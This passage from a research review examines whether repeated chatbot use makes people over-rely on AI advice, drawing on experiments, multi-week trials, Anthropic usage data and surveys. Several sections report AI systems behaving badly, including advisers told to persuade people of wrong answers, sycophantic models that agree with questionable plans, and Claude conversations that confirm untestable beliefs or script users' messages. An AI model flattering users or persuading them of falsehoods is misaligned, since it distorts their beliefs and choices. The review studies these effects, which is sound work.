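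Two studies with scripted or simulated AI measured such learning more closely. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 adults to complete ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants answered for themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers compared each change in that estimate with what a rational learner would do under a similar model:

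change = (outcome − current estimate) / (strength of starting belief + number of answers seen)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a user expects 75% accuracy and this starting belief is worth four experiences, one wrong answer should change the estimate by (0 − 0.75) / (4 + 1), or −0.15, to 60%. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as they should have under the model, which would take this user to about 68%. After four wrong answers in a row, the same user would be at 56% instead of 38%. Such caution would help explain why a consistently wrong adviser could still persuade so many people.

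If people move half the rational step on average, they might be moving halfway every time, or ignoring some answers and responding fully to others. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses the same data to separate rounds in which people didn't change their estimate from rounds in which they learned something. The difference matters because people who ignore most of the evidence may never reach the right estimate, while those who are just slow eventually will.

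Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that someone rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3–4 points higher at the start of the next. If one user had come to expect 90% accuracy from a chatbot on recipes and another 50%, their first estimates of its accuracy on leases would be about 12–16 points apart. Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as a departure from rational learning, but some of it is reasonable when the same system does both tasks.

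With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) had 200 people judge whether a simulated AI was right, using only its stated confidence, over 50 rounds that took most of them about nine minutes. One group saw an overconfident AI, whose answers tended to be right only when its stated confidence was above about 75%. That group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, it accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

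Li and Steyvers estimate that participants in that experiment started out slightly too trusting, expecting the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. The task made learning unusually easy, because the AI's stated confidence was an almost perfect guide to whether it was right, and participants saw no arguments for its answers. Chatbots often sound equally sure of their right and wrong answers, and their users rarely get immediate feedback on 50 answers.

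### Doubting an answer without doubting the adviser

People in the study by Jones and colleagues showed some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. In first rounds across all four experiments, language models persuaded 82% of the people they disagreed with when defending a right answer and 60% when defending a wrong one. The difference was larger among people who were more confident in their own answer. In a statistical model fitted to first and final rounds, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

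Without feedback, these doubts didn't carry over to later rounds. In the third experiment, students resisted many of the wrong answers in the first four rounds, but in the fifth they followed the unreliable adviser as readily as others followed the accurate one. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was bad. That would have been sensible, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so disagreement with their own opinion was poor evidence against the adviser.

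This limits how far the result applies. On these puzzles, people's confidence was a bad guide to whether they were right, and the design kept them from using agreement as a clue. In earlier experiments with human advisers and numerical estimates, which Jones and colleagues cite, people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, partly by comparing the advice with what they already knew. A cook who asks a chatbot for recipes can make a similar comparison and will probably notice if it suggests a cup of salt, but the tenant doesn't know enough to check advice about her lease this way.

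A larger experiment suggests that people can become warier when they recognise errors for themselves. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either a human or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. At the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed human persuaders. The human persuaders' success didn't change over the quiz, but Claude's lead shrank by about one point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth.

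Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Its success on these fell by 1.6 points per question, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when it argued for the right answer. After Claude had defended a wrong answer and people had remained at least 80% confident in the right one, their overall rate of agreement with it fell from 73% to 61%. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model's arguments.

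Sceptical people are more likely to stand firm and would follow Claude less anyway, which may explain part of this before-and-after difference. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants adjusted their beliefs in response to an AI's next recommendation in 11% of cases after it made what looked to them like an obvious mistake, compared with 22% otherwise. Most of that gap disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between people, rounds and recommendations. In the quiz, however, standing firm against a human persuader made no difference to later agreement, so general stubbornness can't easily explain the drop with Claude.

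The two studies had different results on whether people calibrate their reliance on advice without outside help, but they also used different tasks. Liu and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, and people answering alone got 70% of the questions right, so participants had a reason to spot errors and some ability to do so. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy and used puzzles that people answered no better than chance. People ask chatbots both questions they could partly answer themselves and questions they couldn't, though presumably they ask most often about things they don't know.

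### Five rounds compared with a year of use

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues are the most direct evidence so far on how a chatbot's record affects reliance, but participants' experience with the chatbot lasted only a few minutes. Real users may have hundreds of conversations over months, with time in between to learn how the advice turned out or to forget it. Three of the experiments used students aged about 21 at one university. The fourth used a wider group of adults but gave all of them feedback, so the finding that people can't calibrate their reliance without feedback comes only from students.

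The advisers also differed from ordinary chatbots in that they argued for an assigned side whether or not it was true, and were instructed to build rapport and win the participant's trust. An ordinary chatbot's errors are usually unintended, and it may back down when a user objects, so it might be less persuasive when it is wrong. But its errors might be harder to spot if they are rarer and mixed in with many right answers.

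Participants may also have had years of experience with chatbots. Jones and colleagues write that participants trusted language models even without having interacted with them before, but participants were probably new only to the particular adviser. Most of Zhang's students had already used a chatbot in 2023, so few students who took part about two years later can have been new to chatbots. That familiarity could explain the high reliance in the first round, in which case the experiments started too late to show trust growing. The analyses can't test this explanation because they don't compare frequent chatbot users with newcomers.

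Long experience should also make trust harder to shift. Four confirmed errors should lower someone's expectation of 75% accuracy to 38% (3/8) if it was based on four earlier answers, but only to 72% (75/104) if it was based on 100. In the third experiment, four confirmed errors cut persuasion by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with people fully applying a lot of past experience. They may have treated the adviser as new to them, especially since it didn't have a familiar name, or given its recent errors far more weight than their earlier experience. The tenant's trust in a chatbot she has used every day for a year might be harder to shift.

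### Confidence after receiving advice

Colombatto and colleagues studied how exposure affects confidence, using tasks closer to everyday use and giving no feedback about what the advice had missed. In the first of two experiments, 200 people planned four events and could ask for an AI-written plan each time. They asked for one for 81% of the events, and more than half of the plans they then submitted were very similar to the AI's. People who used AI more often in daily life didn't ask for its help more often, but their plans resembled its advice slightly more (a correlation of 0.16). This is another small link between familiarity and reliance among people who had chosen how much to use AI.

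The second experiment randomly assigned about half of its 300 participants to receive the AI's plans for the second and third events, while the rest received none. Everyone planned the first and fourth events alone. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each event. Those who received plans ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI than those who did not, after adjusting for prior confidence.

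Advice seems to have pulled self-confidence towards the middle more than it raised it, although Colombatto and colleagues summarise the effect as an increase. After the second and third events, people with and without advice were equally confident in themselves on average (p = 0.999). The claim of an increase depends on a weaker link between confidence before and after the task among people who received advice (p = 0.04). Taken literally, this means that people who began unsure of themselves ended up a little more confident with the AI's plan than without it, while people who began very sure ended up a little less confident.

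Greater confidence in the AI did not go with more careful checking. Participants who received the AI's plans added back 18% of the steps the researchers had removed, while participants who worked alone included 25% of them.

The gain in confidence may also have been short-lived. Before the fourth event, people who had received two AI-written plans were not reliably more confident in the AI than people who had received none (p = 0.07 for the difference in how the groups changed). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the events may have been too different for confidence to carry over between them, or that two rounds of advice were too few.

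## Trials that follow users for weeks

Trust in an adviser can change over five rounds in one sitting, and it might keep changing over a month of daily use or settle within a few days. Since 2024, researchers have run several trials in which people talk to a chatbot repeatedly for days or weeks. In the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,534 UK adults for two studies. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

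In both studies, half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy. Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the AI had a record of earlier conversations and how closely its style resembled a friend's.

### A dial for friendliness

Kirk and colleagues call a model relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in the user's life, and relationship-avoiding if it is formal and cold. Written instructions can produce either style, but users can talk a model out of its instructions, so the researchers used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations directly.

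A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a series of layers transforms those numbers before the next word comes out. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. From these they trained one fixed list of numbers, the vector. Adding it at a certain layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely:

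steered state = ordinary state + setting × steering vector

In the trial, researchers used a Llama model from Meta at five relationship-seeking settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), where 0 is the model's usual behavior. They estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as this one at 0.3.

Turning up the friendliness dial also made the model more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a warm tone from the effect of agreement, though some single-session experiments do.

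After each conversation, participants rated the AI on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking models and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points between the two kinds of model, and this didn't change over the month.

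Each Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with relationship-seeking models. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access for good, so it may reflect that loss more than a steadily growing bond.

### Attachment and reliance on advice

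Sadness at parting is a sign of attachment, an emotional bond with the chatbot. Someone can be attached to a chatbot without relying on its advice. For example, the tenant might miss her chatbot if the company withdrew it, but still check what it told her about her deposit. Kirk and colleagues count reliance as one of several markers of attachment, but in their results, different factors affect different markers.

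| Rating from 0 to 100 | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Personal topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 | −4.3 |

A friendlier style increased users' feeling of being understood much more than their reliance on the AI, and the effect on reliance was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The topic affected reliance about three times as much as style did. People who talked about their own lives reported relying on the AI more, even though they found it less helpful.

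The wording of the questions may explain this. The reliance score combines ratings of how much people wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions and how far they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone who spent the week debating policy with an AI that always argued in favour had very little advice to act on compared with someone who discussed a difficult boss, which could account for part of the 8.6 points.

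The score doesn't measure over-reliance, because neither question is about the quality of the advice. A person who sensibly agreed to see a doctor would score the same as one who unwisely agreed to skip a medicine. The first question is only about wanting more conversation, not about acting on advice.

People relied on the AI more for personal topics than for political ones, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This is the trial's best sign that reliance changes with contact, but it doesn't show whether reliance rose or fell. The gap could have grown because the personal group relied on the AI more over time or because the political group relied on it less. Kirk and colleagues plot the overall weekly trend in reliance, but their text discusses only the gap. They also don't compare reliance after a month with reliance after a single session. They did make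 that comparison for attachment, and found that people who had talked to the AI for a month had twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to it at the end. However, participants weren't randomly assigned between the month-long and single-session studies.

A smaller trial also found a rise in attachment without a clear rise in reliance. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. They asked 89 participants to spend at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi. The other 60 used AI as they normally would.

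Attachment rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, but the daily users' final average was about 2.6 out of 5, so they still leaned towards disagreeing that they felt attached. Scores on an over-reliance scale rose by 15% and 10%. The 95% confidence interval for that 5-point difference runs from −12 to 22, so the trial can't rule out either no effect or a large one. The scale is again a questionnaire about how dependent people feel, and it doesn't measure how often they accept wrong answers.

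In the exit survey, the daily users agreed more than the others that AI was a primary source of emotional support for them (2.5 against 1.5 out of 5). They did not agree reliably more that they relied on it for important decisions and advice. Talking about feelings with a chatbot for ten minutes a day may well lead people to rely on it for emotional support before they rely on it for advice.

The best-known trial of this kind, which Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published in 2025, lasted four weeks and compared different kinds of conversation and ways of interacting, such as text and voice. It measured psychological and social outcomes, such as loneliness and emotional dependence, so it provides little evidence about whether people follow advice. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the trial's updated report showed no significant effects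 of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

### Willingness to act on advice, session by session

In two trials from 2026, researchers asked participants about the chatbot's advice after every conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind analysed data from 992 people who had talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today".

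Agreement rose by about 0.08 points per session, or a third of a point from the first day to the fifth. It rose even with a chatbot that kept no memory and knew nothing about the user, so growing personalisation can't be the whole cause. Participants also rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful over time. However, the topic changed daily, from the foundations of a good relationship to topics such as setting boundaries with a particular person. Advice on the later topics may just have been easier to act on.

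In the main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. The versions either agreed with users, stayed neutral or challenged them. People who used the agreeable version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used either of the other versions, but these intentions did not strengthen over the three weeks. The only rating that rose was how well people felt the AI understood them.

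The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. This makes a greater willingness to act on agreeable advice look more like over-reliance than anything in the Akbulut or Kirk trials, although nobody established which advice was bad.

The results of the two trials may fit together if willingness grows a little over the first few conversations and then levels off. A rise of a third of a point followed by a plateau could easily look flat across 12 sessions. The timing in Kirk's trial also fits this pattern, because participants first answered the reliance questions on a Friday, after five conversations, and most of the eventual gap between topics was in place by then. Any growth in the first week, the period that Akbulut and colleagues studied, came before that first measurement.

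This is a guess based on trials that differ in many ways, and other trends are less consistent across them. Participants' sense of being understood rose over the three weeks of Ibrahim's trial but fell by 1.7 points a week over the four weeks of Kirk's. The trials used different models and involved different conversations, which may matter more than the number of weeks.

### Useful and useless paperclips

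Those ratings don't measure what people do with bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues tested this once, at the end of the fifth day. They asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and offered 10 cents for each physically possible use, plus 2 dollars if the whole list was valid. Participants could open a window showing 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Ten were sound, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting how many impossible suggestions each participant copied.

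People whose chatbot remembered their earlier conversations copied about 0.1 more impossible suggestions, on average, than people whose chatbot did not. When the chatbot drew on a survey about the user, the difference was about 0.2. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error make a difference much larger than 0.5 unlikely. In an unplanned analysis, people with the remembering chatbot accepted about 0.5 more sound suggestions (p = 0.03).

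The test measures actual behaviour, but it doesn't show whether familiarity makes people rely more on a chatbot's advice. Everyone took it after five days, so it compares kinds of chatbot rather than newcomers with regular users. Testing half the participants on the first day and the other half on the last would have shown whether five days of contact made people less critical.

The task's suggestions also came from a fixed list unrelated to the relationship advice, so trust built up in conversation may not have carried over to them. Some of the "impossible" uses are debatable. One was replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do.

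Kirk and colleagues also collected behavioural data. Each week, participants talked with the AI about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers are saving these results for a separate paper. Repeating such tasks weekly could show whether an AI's influence grows, but a donation decision has no correct answer, so it can't show whether people rely on the AI too much.

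### Advice people said they had followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed the chatbot's advice.

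Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. So did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, since GPT-4o makes suggestions in those conversations too. Right after the conversation, well-being was slightly worse among people who had sought personal advice than among those who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up, it was no better than in the hobby group.

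An AI grader rated the stakes of each conversation's main piece of advice by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people whose advice scored high or very high reported following it. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people didn't adjust their reliance to the stakes. However, the estimate pointed towards less following as stakes rose, and its interval only just included zero, so a modest adjustment remains possible.

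Following advice often isn't over-reliance if the advice is sound, and most of the advice in this trial seems to have been. A filter trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors checked every message and replaced any that it flagged. After the study, the researchers judged only 0.09% of the messages the model had written potentially harmful. The trial therefore shows that people act on a chatbot's advice, but not whether they would have followed bad advice.

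The 75.6% figure is also self-reported. Participants may have wanted to please the researchers or misremembered what they did. They could also interpret "following" loosely when the advice was to sleep more or talk to a partner, and might have counted a single good night's sleep. Some may already have been planning to do what the advice suggested, although the researchers found some evidence against this, since people who had found the advice surprising were more likely to report following it. The comparison with the hobby group doesn't remove these problems, because advice about a hobby asks for different things.

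The trial lasted weeks, but participants used the chatbot for only 20 minutes, so it doesn't show whether reliance grows with use. It does show how much people can rely on a chatbot from the start, at least by their own reports. Its only evidence on familiarity is that more experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice. That difference was barely distinguishable from zero, and self-selection could explain it.

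### Drop-out and assigned use

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but some participants then drop out. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, and Kirk and colleagues kept about 91% of those who began the daily conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues kept 84% of those who talked to an AI. Chandra and colleagues lost a quarter, which they attribute partly to paying people for each part of the study instead of holding back a bonus for finishing. Losses can be much larger over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Only 37% answered, and a quarter of those who did had stopped using chatbots.

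Suppose 100 people start a five-week trial. Reliance rises by 4 points for 75 of them and falls by 12 for the other 25, who have caught the chatbot in mistakes, so the average change is zero. If those 25 get fed up and leave, the trial will show a rise of 4 points. A comparison between two versions of a chatbot is still fair if both lose the same sort of people, and the trials that checked found similar drop-out rates across their groups. But dropouts can distort a trend over time even then, and most of the evidence on growing familiarity consists of trends.

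Assigned use is a different problem, though it has the benefit of removing self-selection. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and sent them daily reminders. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a health-care experiment, randomly offered patients access to a chatbot and let them decide whether to use it. Only 17% did. The estimated effects on those who used it were roughly five times as large as the average effects across everyone offered access, and they apply only to patients who would accept such an offer. A trial that requires conversations also includes people like the other 83%, who would not have used the chatbot by choice.

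Requiring people to use a chatbot also removes much of what might make them rely on it more. In ordinary life, a person who gets a good answer comes back sooner and asks something more important, while a person who gets a bad one may give up. Participants in these trials came back because the researchers paid them, and they mostly talked about subjects from a list rather than decisions they had to make in their own lives.

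As in the experiments with repeated rounds, few participants were probably new to chatbots, so any early growth in reliance may have happened before the trials began. Chandra and colleagues looked for people who had already used at least one of the four services, and a third of those in Kirk's month-long study had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Four weeks of weekday sessions add about 20 conversations to what may already be hundreds.

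## Usage records and surveys

Usage records avoid some of the artificiality of trials, because nobody pays ordinary users to talk to a chatbot or gives them a list of topics. The records also cover far more people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users in 2025 for ChatGPT alone. They also cite research by Chatterji and colleagues (2025) as evidence that people rely on AI assistants to support decisions at work.

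Personal advice seems to make up a small share of conversations, at least with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic sorted conversations from one week in December 2025 by subject. About 40% concerned software development and 38% education or careers, while relationships, health and law each came up in less than 8%. Claude is popular with programmers, so the shares for relationships, health and law may be larger for other chatbots.

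The share of people who have ever asked a chatbot for advice can be much larger than the share of conversations that seek it. Someone who writes code with Claude every day and asks about a rash once a year has sought medical advice, but nearly all their conversations are about code. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), more than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked AI for advice about money. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* gives a similar figure, 55% of 1,000 UK adults over the past year.

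Other surveys found much lower financial use. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* reports that about 18% of American adults have used AI tools for financial guidance. PLANADVISER's *While Clients May Be Using AI, They Still Want Human Support* describes a 2026 survey by the financial guidance company Addition Wealth, in which 74% of respondents used AI in everyday life but only 21% used it for their finances. Question wording may explain much of the gap. A person who once asked a chatbot what a pension is could say yes to having asked about money and no to using AI for financial decisions.

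### How long-standing users differ from newcomers

In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users by length of membership, using a sample of a million conversations from its website between 5 and 12 February 2026. Long-standing users had signed up at least six months earlier, and everyone else counted as new. An automated system sorted the conversations into five types:

- **Directive:** the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little further discussion.
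- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude revise the work together.
- **Learning:** the user asks for explanations.
- **Feedback loop:** the user reports what happened, such as an error message, and Claude tries again.
- **Validation:** the user asks Claude to check the user's own work.

Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces the figures from Anthropic's table.

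| Share of conversations | New users | Long-standing users |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Successful, as judged by Claude | 66.7% | 73.1% |

Long-standing users handed over fewer whole tasks than newer users, and spent more of their conversations revising work and asking for explanations. The opposite would be expected if people simply deferred to a chatbot more as they got used to it. Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that experienced users might automate more, and now treats these figures as evidence against that idea.

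Some of the gap in directive use comes from what people use Claude for. Long-standing users' conversations were more often about work (48.9% against 41.6%) and less often about personal matters or coursework. But this can't explain the whole gap, which is 8.7 points. Even if every personal and coursework conversation were directive and no work conversation were, the 7.3-point shift towards work would lower the directive share by only 7.3 points.

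Differences within those broad categories could still explain the rest. Newer users more often asked for haikus, sports scores and party food, while long-standing users more often brought tasks such as revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups. People rarely need to revise an answer about a sports score. Anthropic's sample week also overlapped with its Super Bowl advertisements, which it says brought in many first-time users. However, the results were similar under other definitions of a long-standing user.

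The directive share across all conversations on Claude's website fell from 39% to 32% between August and November 2025, The Decoder reported. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between new and long-standing users, so changes to the product or its users can apparently alter this measure about as much as six months of membership.

Delegating a task is also different from deferring to the answer. The tenant could ask about her deposit in a single message, read the reply and then ring the tenants' association, and that conversation would count as directive. If she instead discussed the lease with the chatbot for half an hour, asked it to check her letter to the landlord and believed everything it told her, the conversation wouldn't count as directive, even though she would be relying on the chatbot far more.

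Heavy delegation to AI can be sensible for people who know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to Claude. The subject experts weren't necessarily experienced with Claude, but they could presumably tell whether the result was any good.

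### Whether the extra success was real

Anthropic describes long-standing users' success rate as 10% higher, which is the relative increase from 66.7% to 73.1%. To see whether they merely brought easier tasks, the researchers fitted statistical models of this form:

chance of success = b × long-standing user + average for the task + other controls

The first term is 1 for a long-standing user and 0 for a new one, so b is the difference between them after controlling for the other variables in the model. Without controls, b was about 5 percentage points. It fell to about 3 when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company. It was about 4 when they also controlled for the version of Claude, the type of use and the country.

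This rules out the simplest explanation, that long-standing users choose easier tasks. Anthropic suggests that people may learn how to get what they want from AI, but acknowledges two other possible explanations. Early adopters may have been more technically skilled from the start. This kind of self-selection also makes Zhang's link between past use and weight on advice harder to interpret. The sample also contains only users who stayed, and those who got poor results may have left. Following the same users from their first day would help separate learning from these other explanations.

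The measure of success is a bigger problem for studying over-reliance. Claude judged from the conversation whether it had succeeded, and nobody checked what happened next. The conversation may look like a success if the tenant accepts a wrong answer about her deposit and thanks the chatbot, but like a failure if she notices the error and leaves in frustration. A rise in over-reliance could therefore raise the success rate. This is less of a worry for coding, where a user often learns within minutes whether a program runs.

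There is some independent evidence that experienced users get better advice. For a working paper that MIT Sloan summarises, Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 people write requests for financial advice. About half had recently used AI for financial advice or information. The researchers gave the requests to two chatbots on behalf of simulated people aged 22 to 90, who followed the replies when deciding how much to save and where to invest.

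Requests from people without that experience produced advice that led to 5.7% less simulated wealth. The researchers defined a good outcome without asking a chatbot, so this is stronger evidence than Claude's own verdicts. If experienced users get better advice, it makes sense for them to rely on it somewhat more. But the researchers didn't assign the experience here either, and the simulated people followed every recommendation, so the result can't show whether real users know when to ignore one.

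### Conversations that could lead people astray

Most conversations in Anthropic's records are too ordinary to be of much use for studying harmful reliance. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at the company, looked for exceptions in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that don't reflect their real values, or acts against those values.

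Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from deference, much as researchers on advice distinguish over-reliance from reliance. A person can defer to someone else without forming false beliefs or acting against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off in this sense.

A transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential for such effects. After a filter removed purely technical exchanges, a version of Claude rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones. For example, if a user with vague symptoms fears a rare disease, a reply that mentions other causes and recommends a doctor rates "none", while one that confirms the diagnosis without caveats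 rates "severe".

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a theory that nobody could test |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | Claude declares a relative "toxic" and tells the user what to prioritise |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | Claude writes a message to a romantic interest, which the user sends unchanged |

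Mild cases of each type were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The ratings flagged about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5.6% on health and 3% on law and government, but almost none on software. The subjects with the highest rates make up the smallest part of Claude's use.

These figures are shares of conversations, not of users. If 1,000 people have 13 conversations each, and 10 of the 13,000 conversations are severe, which is the rate for beliefs, those 10 could involve ten different people or just one. According to Anthropic, the patterns most often involve people who repeatedly ask for guidance on emotionally charged decisions, so the second case may be closer to the truth.

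In some conversations about romance, users asked Claude 50 to 100 times or more what message to send next. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the timing, such as "wait 3-4 hours", and users mostly accepted these scripts without objection. This looks like heavy reliance, but the researchers could see only separate conversations, so they could not tell whether it had grown since a person started using Claude or had been there from the first day.

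They also rated signs of dependence, such as a user saying they couldn't get through the day without Claude. Severe dependence appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, and users treated Claude as an absolute authority in about 1 in 3,900. Both were associated with a higher potential for distortion, but this might be because people in a crisis depend on a chatbot more and also ask it the questions it handles worst.

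Of conversations on relationships, 9.5% had the potential for distortion, and about 0.6% contained signs that the user had acted on a distorting exchange. The 0.6% figure is probably an undercount, because few people later tell a chatbot what they did with its advice. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people, three quarters said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice.

### Ratings and the rise over time

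Users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. In these rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than usual when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. As in the experiments on sycophancy, they seem to have liked being told they were right.

The ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. Some wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. But users who had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it still rated the conversations highly. This difference fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback was important, because a user can get an angry reply from an ex-partner within hours but hold a false belief for years without being challenged.

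The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Growing familiarity could explain this, since people who have used a chatbot for a year may be more comfortable raising private matters with it and asking what they should do. Sharma and colleagues mention a change in users' trust as one possibility but say they can't identify the cause.

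The model also changed when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, around the time the rise became clearer. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which counts against greater sycophancy as the explanation. New models could affect the figures in other ways, for example by writing personal messages well enough that people want to send them.

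The rise could also come from a change in which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are complaints about failures such as broken code and 10 have serious potential for distortion. If a better model halves the complaints, the number of rated conversations falls to 800 and the share with serious potential for distortion rises from 1% to 1.25%, even though nobody has changed how they use Claude for advice.

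New users are another possible cause, which would weaken the case that familiarity is responsible. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude's website between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because more casual users were signing up. Sharma and colleagues studied an earlier period, but if something similar happened then, newcomers would have brought more of the subjects on which distortion is common. People who had joined a year before used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users.

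Comparing users by how long they have been members would help to settle this. If familiarity were the cause, the rate should rise over time among people who joined in the same month, even within a single subject such as relationships. Anthropic has compared success in roughly this way, but Sharma and colleagues report results for all users together.

### Use and trust in surveys

Researchers can use surveys to reach people who don't use chatbots and to ask about trust directly. Surveys could show whether users trust AI more than non-users do, and whether trust rises as more people become users. People often confuse these two questions, but the first can be true without the second.

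For example, in a hypothetical group of 100 people whose opinions never change, 20 are enthusiasts, 40 are curious and 40 are wary. Sixteen of the enthusiasts trust AI, as do 16 of the curious and 4 of the wary. Only the enthusiasts use AI in the first year, and the curious join them in the second.

| Share who trust AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80% (16 of 20) | 53% (32 of 60) |
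| Non-users | 25% (20 of 80) | 10% (4 of 40) |
| Everyone | 36% | 36% |

Users trust AI much more than non-users in both years. Trust also falls steeply in both groups, although nobody has changed their mind, because the non-users who became users trusted AI less than the first users but more than the remaining non-users. A headline about falling trust among users could therefore be true even if no user had become more sceptical. To detect a real change of opinion, researchers would need the combined figure for users and non-users, or a survey that questions the same people again.

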